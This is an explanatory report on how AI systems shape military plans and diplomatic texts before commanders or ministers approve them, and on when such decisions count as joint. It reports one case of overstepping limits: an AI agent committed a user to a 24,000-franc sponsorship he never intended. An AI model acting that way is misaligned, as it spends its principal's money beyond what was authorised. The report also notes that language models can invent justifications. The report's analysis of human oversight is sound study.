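# Joint human–AI decision-making in military command and diplomatic negotiation, and its oversight

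## How staffs prepare decisions for commanders and ministers

In joint human–AI decision-making in military command and diplomacy, people and AI systems both shape the content of a decision, and someone approves it before anyone has independently re-examined the AI's part. A general still signs the order and a minister the treaty, but AI is used earlier, to sift the intelligence, propose options, rank them or draft the text. The subject covers only decisions that people formally approve. It excludes weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, which raise separate problems and have their own legal debate.

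Commanders and ministers seldom prepare their own decisions. They depend on a staff process, an established routine in which subordinates gather facts, compare options and draft a decision for approval. AI systems are used at particular steps in this routine, and their influence depends a good deal on which step.

### From mission to order

The US Army calls its version the military decision-making process. *Military Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) describes it as a systematic way for commanders and staffs to apply doctrine and critical and creative thinking to a problem. Army doctrine divides it into seven steps. Other Western armies differ in the details but follow much the same order.

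Suppose a higher headquarters orders a brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, to cross a river within three days. The staff first collects the maps, orders and recent reports, and works out how much time it has. It then analyses the mission, including tasks the order doesn't mention, such as clearing mines from the approach road. The intelligence section writes an estimate of what the ground allows, what forces the enemy has, what they will probably do and what they could do that would cause the most harm. The commander approves a restated mission and gives guidance on the kind of plan he or she wants.

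Next the staff develops courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the mission that specifies which units go where, when, and with what support. The brigade's staff might sketch a crossing at a damaged bridge, another at a ford upstream, and a feint at one to cover a crossing at the other. It drops any option that the brigade lacks the time or equipment to carry out, or that would lead to too many deaths, and the commander may never hear of it. Officers then play each remaining option against the enemy's likely responses, move by move, and note where it fails.

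Staffs often compare the remaining options using a weighted sum. They choose criteria, give each a weight, score every option on each criterion, multiply the scores by the weights and add the results. For example, the bridge might score 3 for speed and 1 for safety, while the ford scores 1 for speed and 3 for safety. The bridge wins by 7 to 5 if speed counts double, but the ford wins by the same margin if safety does, so changing the weights can change the recommendation even when the facts about the river stay the same.

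Finally, the staff briefs the commander, who picks an option, alters one or sends them all back, and the staff turns the choice into a written order. Kuczynski insists that the process needs the commander's involvement as well as a practised staff, and commanders do step in before the final briefing. But at that briefing they are given an option set, the list of choices that reaches the person who decides. It may be only two or three options on a slide, but these depend on hundreds of smaller judgements that other people made.

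### From instructions to signature

A foreign ministry mostly produces words. A negotiation starts with instructions on what the government wants, what its delegation may concede, and what the delegation must refer back to the capital. An official drafts the papers, and other departments then clear them.

The State Department's *Action and Clearance Procedures* set formal rules for preparing decisions. One office holds "action" on a matter, which means it consults, drafts, chooses which offices must clear the draft, and follows up on their answers. An office with a substantial interest may concur or dissent. If the two sides cannot settle a dissent, the action office must submit the proposal and the dissent to an official senior to both. When the decision belongs to the Secretary of State, it arrives as an action memorandum, a paper that asks for a decision. The 2008 text of the department's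 *Correspondence Handbook* lists a separate form for cases where the bureaus make different recommendations.

The clearance rules also limit the amount of checking. The action officer normally seeks clearance from one person in each office, at the lowest appropriate level. When time is short and the clearing officer knows the matter well, they can approve the substance by telephone without seeing the full document. In an emergency the action bureau may skip clearance and inform the omitted offices afterwards.

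In *American Foreign Policy Decision-Making at the Agency Level*, Jager (2023), a former military adviser at the State Department, describes how staff prepare an arms-control paper for a deputy secretary. The deputy secretary needs it for a meeting of the National Security Council, the president's forum for coordinating foreign policy. The task passes down through an under secretary and a bureau to a single office, whose staff write the draft. If the issue is complicated, several dozen offices may then work on the draft, and they generally approve it only with edits that protect their own interests. By the end, officials have dealt with hundreds of edits and comments, sometimes thousands. The person who has to deliver an approved statement may get the final version only minutes beforehand. Jager credits the system with drawing on many experts and keeping policy consistent, but faults it for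 haste and for compromises that solve little.

The delegation meets another government that has cleared positions of its own. Negotiators put brackets around words they have not agreed, report home, and ask for new instructions when their existing ones don't cover a point. If there is time, they may send new wording back to the departments for clearance. Once the text is settled, the negotiators often initial it, and it is then signed by a minister or by an envoy with formal authority, known as full powers. Many treaties bind a state only after it ratifies them.

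### Approving what one has not checked

Leaders hardly ever review a decision in full, which would mean personally examining every fact, assumption and inference it rests on. This is largely because there is too much to read. Jager supposes that each of the State Department's 300-odd bureaus, embassies and consulates clears ten products a week, a hypothetical figure that would mean more than 10,000 clearance processes a month. Even at a tenth of that rate, the Secretary of State could not read all the papers, let alone trace their claims back to the original cables. Leaders also often lack the necessary expertise. A brigade commander, for example, usually cannot recalculate what load a damaged bridge will bear.

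Large organisations split review among different people, so that each checks a part and nobody checks the whole. Lawyers check the legal paragraphs, the regional bureau considers how neighbouring countries will see the plan, and engineers assess the bridge if the plan involves one. The State Department's rules present this division as a deliberate way to save effort, and warn that overburdening the clearance process can do as much harm as having no coordination.

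Armies also delegate decisions down the chain of command. NATO's definition of mission command combines a clear, centrally set intent with "decentralised execution", so the superior sets the goal but need not say how to achieve it. The idea goes back to the Prussian reforms of the nineteenth century, when distances and speeds grew too great for one headquarters to run a battle. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* criticises NATO's wording for suggesting that subordinates are left only the execution. Even Russia's rigidly centralised system leaves execution to subordinates, so on that reading the term would mean very little. The article instead proposes centralising only the intent and letting subordinates decide as much as possible for themselves.

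In staff work, the staff does most of the thinking behind a decision but the commander makes it, whereas under mission command the commander delegates the decision itself to a subordinate. The commander remains answerable in both cases, since the usual military formula is that a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility.

A leader can approve work on these terms without being negligent, provided there are good grounds for trusting it. The intelligence officer who wrote the estimate is in the room and can say which part is guesswork. A rival bureau has good reason to point out a weak argument, and its dissent reaches the leader under the bureau's name. A leader who knows the staff also knows whose optimism to discount, and can ask about a figure that looks odd. These safeguards fail fairly often, especially in a rush. They also depend on people and offices, so nobody can assume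 that they hold for software.

### Software in the staff process

Staffs have used computers for decades. A decision-support system is software that informs, ranks or recommends but does not carry out the decision. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, distinguish older, rule-based systems from those that learn from data. A rule-based program always gives the same output for a given input, as when it calculates an aircraft's range from fuel and speed, and an officer can check the formula. A learning system extracts statistical patterns from large datasets, and even a specialist may struggle to trace how it reached an output. Nadibaidze and colleagues also distrust the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human judgement, when some reported uses appear to have weakened that judgement.

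Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, sorts the uses of such systems into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive. For the brigade at the river, a descriptive tool plots known enemy positions on a map, a predictive one estimates where the enemy's reserves will be on the third day, and a prescriptive one recommends crossing at the ford. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, further distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as a forecast of the river's depth, from predictions of what people will do. CSET argues that accurate models and directly observed data are lacking for predictions about people, yet both kinds can look equally reliable on a commander's screen.

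Large language models are AI systems, trained on text, that can summarise, reason, draft and converse. They suit staff work unusually well because so much of it is reading and writing. CSET warns that they can state false information confidently, invent justifications for it, and make users more willing to accept a bad recommendation. An AI agent goes further and uses tools to carry out a task of several steps, with little supervision between them. For example, an official might ask an agent to prepare a file for tomorrow's meeting. The agent searches the cables, decides which ones matter, summarises them and drafts talking points, and the official sees only the talking points.

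By late 2026 the US armed forces were using these tools routinely. The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial language models, in December 2025. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, quotes an official who said that nine months later 1.7 million of the Pentagon's 3 million personnel had used it, about half a million of them almost daily, and that staff had built 100,000 agents. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reports a higher figure from another official that same week. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and neither shows how much of the use touched operational decisions rather than office chores. The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is closer to command. It is the US military's main AI-enabled platform for combining intelligence and planning strikes, and US forces used it in the Iran war. Harper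 (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that it had passed 100,000 users by September, and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. That saves labour, but it may also leave a staff with fewer separate systems to check against one another. In 2024 Nadibaidze and colleagues had already reviewed reported uses outside the United States, in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

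On the diplomatic side, the State Department runs its own chatbot, StateChat, and has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*, a write-up of a webcast with a technology supplier. IBTimes UK's *US State Department Outlines AI Expansion Strategy in New Enterprise Playbook* (2026) describes a July 2026 departmental playbook that covers StateChat's expansion across diplomatic posts. The department's newer documents use "super intelligence" where older ones use "AI", because of an internal order that DiMolfetta and Heckman describe in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (2026).

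### Executing, approving and shaping

Shaping a decision, approving it and carrying it out are separate roles, which people often confuse when they argue about AI in command and diplomacy. If the brigade commander plans the river crossing personally and sends uncrewed ferries, machines carry out a decision that a human shaped and approved. Suppose instead that software generates forty possible crossings and passes on three, and a language model writes the intelligence estimate. The commander picks one of the three and soldiers carry it out. Humans perform every visible act, but software did much to shape the decision. An ambassador who signs a text containing a compromise sentence that a model drafted is in a similar position.

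The usual terms for human control describe people's roles at the end of the process, when the use of force is approved and carried out. As Bode explains them, a person "in the loop" must authorise the use of force, a person "on the loop" supervises and may have a short time to veto it, and "off the loop" means that no human takes part. Bode objects that focusing on the final stage draws attention away from earlier ones, such as the preparation of data, and that a human placed at the end may provide only the appearance of control.

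A commander's approval still matters a great deal, because refusing to sign stops a plan whether people or an AI system wrote it. But refusal works best when the commander can see what is wrong, and a briefing doesn't show the options that were discarded. A commander shown three of forty possible river crossings can reject all three without ever learning that one of the others was better.

Human staffs discard options too. An operations officer who leaves a river ford out of a plan because it looks like too much trouble shapes the decision just as a program could, and armies have accepted this for two centuries. So AI's having shaped part of a plan or treaty text is not enough by itself to distinguish a joint human–AI decision from ordinary staff work.

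## When a decision counts as made jointly by people and AI

Whether a decision is joint depends on how the human and AI contributions fit together and on how far people check the AI's share. Much everyday use of AI in a headquarters or ministry falls short of a joint decision. There are four relations to tell apart, in order of how much the AI can settle:

1. Consulting a tool: a person puts a narrow question to a system, gets a narrow answer and works out alone what follows from it. An engineer asks how far a loaded ferry can travel on its fuel.
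2. Taking advice: a person who already has the options, and reasons for and against each, hears which one the system recommends and weighs that against the rest. The planners have sketched crossings at the bridge and the ford, and the software favours the ford.
3. Choosing from an AI-made option set: the system generates or filters the options, and the person picks one or rejects them all. The commander compares three crossings carefully but never sees the other thirty-seven.
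4. Deciding jointly: people and AI both shape the content, their contributions depend on each other, and no human independently re-examines the AI's part before approval.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a paper on liability for harm caused by AI agents, defines tool use in much the same way, as use in which the person keeps step-by-step control. Yao classifies stages of an interaction rather than whole incidents, which suits staff work because the relation between person and system can change within the hour. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*, analysts ask a system for a ranked list of targets. The list is advice if the analysts already know the candidates. An analyst then picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, so the system now supplies the options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for a plan that uses only the forces already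 in position, and the system returns one with a larger blast radius. The officers weigh the extra danger to civilians. Whether they have decided jointly with the system depends on whether anyone examines the basis for its estimates.

### Three conditions for a joint decision

A decision counts as joint only if it would have differed in some respect that matters had the AI produced another output that its instructions also allowed. This excludes rule-based calculators, because the engineer's question allows them only one answer. A language model told to summarise the threat at the crossing, however, could write dozens of acceptable summaries, and some of them would result in the brigade going to the ford.

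The human and AI parts must also depend on each other. The AI's output responds to what people contribute to this decision, such as the commander's guidance or a rejected draft, and people then respond to the output. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulate such a loop. An imaginary operator and AI system spend an hour assessing whether a cyberattack on a coastal city's air defences would do disproportionate harm to civilians. The operator labels civilian systems at risk, the AI returns graphs of what might happen, and each becomes more competent with feedback from the other. Workload slows the operator's learning, and a volatile environment reduces the AI's competence. Both improve for half an hour, but then trust collapses and the AI loses most of its delegated authority. Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values, so the simulation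 illustrates mutual dependence but does not show that real teams behave this way.

The final condition is that no human has independently re-examined the AI's part before approval. Re-examining it means going back to the evidence or reasoning behind the output and reaching one's own view, without assuming the output is right. Any competent officer can do this on the commander's behalf. Reading a summary to see whether it sounds plausible is not enough, and neither is asking another model. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) notes that different systems may reuse the same data or inherit the same framing. If three officers each check a third of an AI-written estimate, they have covered those parts, but if the AI also combined the parts into a conclusion, someone still has to check how it combined them.

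The definition classifies decisions, not systems. If the same software gives the same output on two days, the decision may be joint on Monday but ordinary staff work on Tuesday because the staff had time to redo the analysis that day. The definition also applies to particular matters within a decision, so the choice of route in an order may be joint while the choice of timing is wholly human.

### Autonomy and command

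Most scales of human involvement do not measure whether people and AI made a decision jointly. In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose a scale with five levels. Both work at the US National Defense University, but the scale is not university policy.

| Level | What the system does | The human role |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, makes recommendations | Decides directly |
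| 2. Advisory | Prioritises options, makes predictions, shapes courses of action | Keeps primary authority while relying on the AI |
| 3. Supervisory autonomy | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts within set parameters | Oversees and can intervene |
| 4. Conditional autonomy | Selects and acts within defined missions | Designs and authorises beforehand |
| 5. High autonomy | Directs its own actions in complex environments | Oversees strategy, away from the moment of action |

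From level 3 upwards, the scale describes who carries out a task. All four relations fit into levels 1 and 2, so a joint decision can arise even at these low levels. Annett and Giordano warn that framing effects start to shape perception at level 2, before anyone deliberates.

Another five-step measure, the Human Agency Scale, runs from tasks that AI handles alone to tasks that need continuous human involvement. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) uses it to classify conversations between people and AI. The scale's middle step is an "equal partnership" in which the two outperform either alone. Under this definition, people and AI are equal partners only if working together improves the result, but a joint decision may well be worse than the one the commander or the software would have made alone.

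*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative to the more familiar "meaningful human control", the requirement that people keep enough understanding of and influence over a use of force to answer for it. Hepworth and colleagues read that requirement as direct supervision with the power to intervene. They object that such supervision gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful and fails when the enemy cuts the communications link. Their "meaningful human command" extends mission command to machines, so that the machines work out for themselves how to carry out the commander's intent.

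In one fictional example, a commander has to use an uncrewed ground vehicle to get a wounded soldier to surgery. The vehicle's software offers a fast route over open ground, a partly covered track, and a slow, well-hidden path. The commander studies the predicted times and risks, picks the covered track, and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to report any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. Later, in a radio dead zone, a fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle takes it, and the commander approves it afterwards.

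Hepworth and colleagues present this as human command with AI-supported control, which is a fair description of the drive. The choice of route is less clearly a human decision. The software draws up options from the commander's guidance, and the commander chooses concealment only after seeing those options and the software's estimates. In the story, nobody checks the estimates independently. Under the three conditions, the route is a joint decision, even though the commander issues every order. That may be acceptable when a soldier is bleeding, but if we describe command as starting with the commander's intent, we can miss how much AI helped form that intent.

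### Rival accounts of who decides

On the instrument view, only people decide, and AI is a tool they use, like a telescope. It may aid a decision but not make the final choice. Most official statements take this view. War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, quotes Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy secretary of defense: "There is always a human responsible for the use of force." *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, requires any recommendation that could affect operations or weapons to pass a human-approval gate and to come with a justification that the person can trace to its sources. The justification matters more than the gate, because specialised agents, each with access to part of the data, have already done the analysis by then, and a traceable justification lets the person re-examine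 it.

The instrument view is right about who commits the force, but it doesn't explain where the content of the decision came from. Theories of shared action look more promising on that question.

The philosopher Michael Bratman explains acting together through the plans of individuals. *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022) gives five building blocks of a shared intention, using the example of two people who intend to travel to Boston together. Each person intends that they travel there together. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out forcing the other into the trunk of the car. Each intends that they respond to one another along the way and that their sub-plans mesh, meaning that the two can carry them out together. Each keeps the intention only as long as the other does. All this is largely out in the open between them.

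Yao applies these conditions to AI agents and finds only a "functional illusion" of shared activity. The agents adjust to feedback and break goals into steps, but Yao argues that they form no intention that "we" do anything. People nevertheless treat them as partners and check them less. Yao cites a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He woke to find that the agent had committed him to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, a step that did not mesh with his plan.

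Bratman's account cannot show, however, that AI never shares in a decision, because he offers sufficient conditions and deliberately leaves open whether they are necessary. The account also fits commands and ministries badly, even when everyone in them is human. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, limits it to small groups without unequal authority, such as two people singing a duet. He excludes an orchestra with a conductor, and a brigade is similar because it has a commander. *The Autonomous Conductor*, an article from the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, suggests that AI might leave a commander like a conductor who stays on the podium while the tempo, score and cues increasingly come from elsewhere.

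Bratman has a separate theory for institutions. In *Shared Intention, Organized Institutions*, an institution's intentions are outputs of its procedural rules and need no matching intention among its members. Roth (2023), reviewing Bratman's later book *Shared and Institutional Agency*, adds that the book separates this kind of intention from reasons. So a ministry could intend what a treaty article commits it to even if its officials never shared that intention. The same would presumably be true if an AI drafted the article and it went through the usual clearances.

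Christian List and Philip Pettit go further and hold that an organisation can be an agent in its own right. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) says that an agent must represent how things are, represent how it would like them to be, and be able to act on both representations. List argues that the best theories of firms and states must treat them as agents to explain their behaviour, and that this gives provisional grounds for thinking they are agents.

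An organisation's view can also differ from its members' views. Suppose three officers agree that the brigade should cross the river only if the bridge will hold and the enemy's reserves are far away.

| Officer | Will the bridge hold? | Are the reserves far away? | Should the brigade cross? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intelligence | Yes | No | No |
| Operations | No | Yes | No |
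| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the headquarters decides every question by majority vote, it accepts both premises but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. It can restore consistency by voting only on the premises, but then it crosses even though most of its officers oppose crossing. List cites formal results on such problems, developed with Pettit.

List also suggests that group agents are a sort of artificial intelligence, running on social instead of electronic hardware, and that technology may blur the line between the two. On this view, a headquarters full of language models makes the decision, and the AI is one of its working parts. But group agency doesn't determine whether a decision is joint, because a headquarters that re-examined every AI estimate would be as much an agent as one that checked nothing. List also notes that people can act together without forming a group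 agent, as workers do when they strike. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) records that the moral responsibility of collectives remains contested. The programme for the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's conference *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) included a talk on whether a mixed human–AI group could be blameworthy.

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, divide AI's role in decisions to go to war into automated self-defence, in which a machine could start a conflict, and decision support, in which humans remain the "final arbiters". They deny that language models deliberate, understand or exercise judgement. That claim is disputed for current systems, but their main worry does not depend on it. A president may keep sole authority over nuclear weapons and still merely endorse outputs that he or she can neither understand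 nor audit. Governments also try to predict one another's choices by assuming that human fear and forbearance guide them. That assumption may fail when AI has shaped those choices, even if a human made the final one. Erskine and Miller thus reject AI as a decision-maker but take its influence very seriously, and asking only who decides makes that influence easy to miss.

### The argument from intentions and authority

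The case against joint decisions has four premises:

1. Anyone who shares in a decision must have intentions about it.
2. AI systems have no intentions.
3. Anyone who shares in a decision must have the authority to make it.
4. AI systems have no authority.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough for the conclusion, and so are 3 and 4.

Whether AI systems have intentions depends on how much an intention requires. List's three requirements are modest, and he thinks sophisticated AI systems can meet them, though he allows that weaker ones may be just advanced tools. Yao's standard, which includes commitments and common knowledge, is much harder to meet. Even if Yao is right, the argument still depends on premise 1, and ordinary staff work counts against it. A clearing officer can edit one paragraph to protect a bureau without intending that "we" reach any decision, or even caring what is decided, and the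 edit still becomes part of what the minister approves.

Premise 4 is true of formal authority, since no army lets software issue orders in its own right. It is less clearly true of practical authority. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of AI at work, distinguishes the role a system's outputs play from who issues the decision and who must answer for it. It describes workplaces where an AI output becomes the default directive through habit or peer expectation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that an agent's choice of sources "confers decision rights", because it determines what information the commander reasons with. An agent often gains these rights without the organisation ever deciding to grant them.

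Premise 3 is false in any case, because if sharing in a decision required authority, human staffs would never share in one. The operations officer, for example, drew up the plan for the brigade to cross the river but has no authority to order the crossing.

Hill answers the whole argument by defining participation by function. Under this definition, an AI system takes part when its outputs affect the representations people use to form a decision, for instance by selecting evidence or generating alternatives. The system doesn't need consciousness, intention or the right to authorise anything.

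A defender of the instrument view can object, with some justification, that this changes the meaning of "decide". Hill reserves "decision" for the selection or authorisation that commits an organisation to act. In that sense, the commander decides alone, based on a judgement that people and AI formed together. E-International Relations' *AI Enabled Decisions* instead treats a decision as the output of a process, and compares bringing in AI to cooking with chilli powder instead of nutmeg. The definition uses "joint" in this second sense, to describe how the decision's content arose. The disagreement is mostly about wording, but it matters when someone infers from the signature that a human worked out the plan, or from the word "joint" that the software shares the blame. Erskine and Miller fear that leaders will find the second inference tempting. The definition does not support that inference,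 because responsibility depends on further facts, such as what the commander could have known.

### Hard cases

Suppose a brigade's printed map shows a bridge that a flood has carried away, and the staff plans a crossing there without sending anyone to look. The plan depends on the map, but the map would show the same bridge whatever the commander wanted, so this is just an error in a source. A live digital map is harder to classify. Hepworth and colleagues describe AI that merges sensor data into a single picture and recommends nothing. They accept that it influences people, but add that this "could be said about every piece of information". If the system shows everyone the same picture, it is still a map. But if it selects what to display in response to the commander's questions about this crossing, and its omissions change the plan, it meets the first two conditions.

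A trusted chief of staff seems to meet all three. The chief discards options and drafts the order from the commander's guidance, and the commander signs it without reviewing the work. By the functional test, the two made that decision jointly, and there is no good reason to deny it. Hill accepts that forming a judgement and authorising it were already separate before AI. On Hill's account, AI can change the volume and speed of contributions and how easy it is to produce explanations that look complete. Hill is mainly concerned with a "formation–authorisation gap", the difference between the grounds that a sound commitment needs and those that the person authorising it can still reach, understand and challenge. A joint decision is not necessarily badly grounded, because the gap can be small if the caveats reach the person authorising it. The gap can also be large where no AI took part.

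Suppose the chief of staff gets the plan from a language model and presents it as their own work, so the commander believes that only people were involved. It is still a joint human–AI decision, because the conditions do not require anyone to know that it is. In Bratman's model of sharing, by contrast, everyone involved knows the relevant intentions. If the chief of staff had worked through the plan again from the evidence, the plan would have been ordinary staff work.

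When an AI only ranks the options, one needs to know whether a different order would have led to a different choice to tell whether the decision was joint. Suppose the staff writes five courses of action and software ranks them. If the commander studies all five and compares them afresh, a human has re-examined the ranking and the decision is not joint. But if there is time to brief the commander on only the top two, the ranking has determined which options the commander considers. The software does the same thing in both cases, so a description of the software is not enough to show whether the decision was joint.

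An AI may draft only one clause of a treaty. Hill treats a one-off drafting request like this as a lesser form of participation than a recurring advisory workflow. It is also usually easier to check, because the whole contribution is on the page. Humans have re-examined the clause if a lawyer checks it against the delegation's instructions and would have struck it out had it failed. If everyone assumes that someone else has read it, the two governments may sign a treaty in which that clause was decided jointly by people and AI and the rest by people alone. A single clause can matter a great deal if it sets out when a state may withdraw.

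The most difficult case is a commander who rejects the AI's plan but keeps its framing of the problem. Suppose the system scores three river crossings by how many hours each takes. The commander dislikes all three and designs a fourth, preferring it because it is faster. A count of accepted and rejected recommendations would record this as an independent human decision. But the decision is joint in its aim if the AI introduced speed as the criterion, nobody questioned it, and another criterion would have led the commander to wait for the water to fall.

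The commander may sincerely deny this. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), a study of moral choices, participants who saw an AI model's reasoning said it steered them towards the "correct" answer, but they did not feel they had given up their agency. One insisted that the authorship was theirs alone. These remarks show that people can feel in full control while being steered, but not how often this happens.

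This point has limits, because someone has framed every problem before it reaches a commander. If higher headquarters ordered a crossing within three days, the emphasis on speed came from headquarters and the AI only repeated it. The AI contributes the framing only where people's instructions left it open. Telling the model to argue the other side is not enough to re-examine that framing because, as Hill notes, the disagreement it generates may still depend on the same model and sources. Someone has to examine the river problem using other evidence, such as reports from troops already on the bank. If the commander does that and still chooses speed, the aim is no longer joint.

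## How AI can shape a military plan before the commander sees it

AI can now contribute to nearly all the small judgements that a staff makes between receiving a higher headquarters' order and giving the final briefing. The brigade with three days to cross a river could use AI at each stage of its planning. Armies disclose too little for outsiders to judge how close any of them is to doing so, according to *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026), a South Korean proposal for automating the planning phase. But techniques exist for every stage. A mistake or preference that enters at one stage usually carries over into the next.

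### Selecting reports and framing the problem

Suppose the brigade has received 600 reports from patrols, drones, engineers and neighbouring units, and a planner asks the system about the state of the crossing sites. Such systems commonly use retrieval. The software has already converted each report into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question the same way, finds the reports whose numbers are closest, and passes perhaps twenty of them to a language model, which writes a summary. The other 580 have no effect on the answer. One of them might be a patrol's note that farmers are moving their cattle uphill. An experienced officer could read that as a sign of a coming flood, but the note mentions neither the river nor the ford, so it may rank too low to be included.

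The summary can also lose a caveat, so a ford reported as "probably passable for light vehicles" becomes "passable". Human staffs do this too, and some loss is necessary. Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, want AI to condense field reports on their way up and distil guidance on its way down. They treat the resulting difference in what each level knows as a pillar of mission command, not a limitation. Their view has some merit, because a commander who read all 600 reports would have too little time to command.

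Missing data is harder to notice than a bad summary. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) studied how AI might help with ammunition supply and air planning. They found that the main obstacle was access to data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. If the engineers' survey of the riverbed is on somebody's laptop, the system cannot retrieve it, and the summary may look complete without it.

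The staff then analyses the mission. Park and colleagues propose using a language model to interpret the higher headquarters' plan, while other models combine images, text and maps into a picture of the terrain and the enemy. Small differences in how the language model words the mission can change which options the staff considers. If it restates the mission as getting the brigade's vehicles across quickly, the staff will look for places where vehicles can cross. If it restates the mission as putting a force across that can hold the far bank, the staff can also consider sending infantry in boats.

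The forecast of what the enemy will do matters at least as much. Park and colleagues warn that a plan depends heavily on the enemy's expected course of action, so a bad forecast can ruin an otherwise sound plan. If the software predicts that the enemy's reserves will defend the bridge, the ford looks safe. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) cite research showing that few tactical or operational models, other than physics-based ones, have ever been adequately validated. They add that no amount of data removes all uncertainty about an opponent's choice, and compare forecasting that choice to predicting the next move in rock, paper, scissors.

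### Generating courses of action

Software can generate options by search. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes a program that systematically searches for better starting positions for a ground force and simulates the fight from each. It can also run as an "anytime" algorithm, which the staff can interrupt at any moment to take the best answer so far. In some scenarios it finishes a full analysis quickly enough to help during the battle. How best to group the results for the brigade's commander is still an open question, and it matters because the five highest-scoring plans may all be versions of the bridge crossing.

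A search covers only the moves its programmers have defined. If borrowing a neighbouring brigade's bridge is not among them, the search will not find it, even with more computing power. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, has a similar limit. *IFPV* (2026), a Chinese paper on automated planning, notes that such methods typically need their possible situations, actions and rewards defined beforehand.

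A language model has no fixed list of moves. It writes a plan piece by piece, following the prompt and patterns from its training, so it might well suggest borrowing the bridge. It might also write a plan that reads well but assigns the same engineers to two sites at once. *IFPV* argues that the central weakness of automated planning is that existing methods struggle to produce plans a force can carry out with the resources it has. The paper therefore pairs several AI agents that write plans with a separate stage that verifies them.

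The US Army's research laboratory is studying a system of this type called COA-GPT. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025), the staff enters text and images about the mission, and a language model supplied with military doctrine proposes a course of action within seconds. The staff asks for changes in ordinary language, and the model revises the plan. Once the staff approves it, the program simulates the plan and scores the result. Gallitelli, a major in the Italian Army, describes this as the staff and the AI creating the plan together. The process meets the condition that the human and AI contributions depend on each other.

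### Simulating and scoring them

A combat simulation moves units across a digital map according to rules for speed, detection and losses, and is often run many times. COA-GPT scores the outcome by adding 10 points for eliminating an enemy force or seizing key terrain and subtracting 10 when a friendly unit is lost or retreats. It also counts casualties on both sides separately.

Suppose the bridge assault destroys four enemy units and takes the far bank, but the brigade loses two of its own units. It earns 40 + 10 − 20 = 30 points. A crossing at the ford that avoids the enemy and takes the same bank without losses earns only 10, though most commanders would prefer that result. Gallitelli makes this criticism in general terms, comparing the count of enemy losses to the "body count" that misled American commanders in Vietnam. He also objects that the simulation assumes exact knowledge of where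 every unit is and leaves out friction, the small mishaps that add up and slow everything in war, such as a column getting stuck in mud.

Even with a perfect simulation, someone has to decide how much each result matters. In the example below, the staff scores three crossings from 0 to 10 on speed, safety and surprise. It then totals each crossing's scores twice, using different weights.

| Course of action | Speed | Safety | Surprise | Total with weights 45/35/20 | Total with weights 35/45/20 |
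|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 9 | 3 | 4 | 5.90 (first) | 5.30 (third) |
| Ford | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.80 (second) | 5.80 (second) |
| Ferries | 2 | 9 | 6 | 5.25 (third) | 5.95 (first) |

The bridge's first total, for instance, is 0.45 × 9 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.20 × 4 = 5.90. Moving ten percentage points from speed to safety reverses the order. If speed and safety each get 40%, the ford comes first with 5.80 and the other two tie at 5.60. So any of the three can come first under weights that a reasonable officer might choose. If there is time to brief only two options, the commander won't see the ferries under the original weights, or the bridge after the ten-point shift.

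Commanders seldom give their guidance in percentages. If one says "get across fast, but I won't accept heavy losses", a language model could weight speed and losses 45/35 or 35/45 with equal justification. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) describes an experiment in which two companies' tools ranked their recommendations by the situation and the commander's intent. An airman who took part said that the AI usually gave its reasons. Reasons help, but "fastest crossing with acceptable losses" would sound persuasive under either set of weights. To re-examine the ranking, an officer needs to see the weights and know roughly how small a change would alter the result.

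### Wording the order

After the commander chooses a plan, the staff has to turn a sketch and a few notes into orders for every unit. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list automating this kind of work as one of six functions that define an AI decision-support system. The others are taking in data, generating insights, letting users build their own displays, sharing information and connecting to existing systems.

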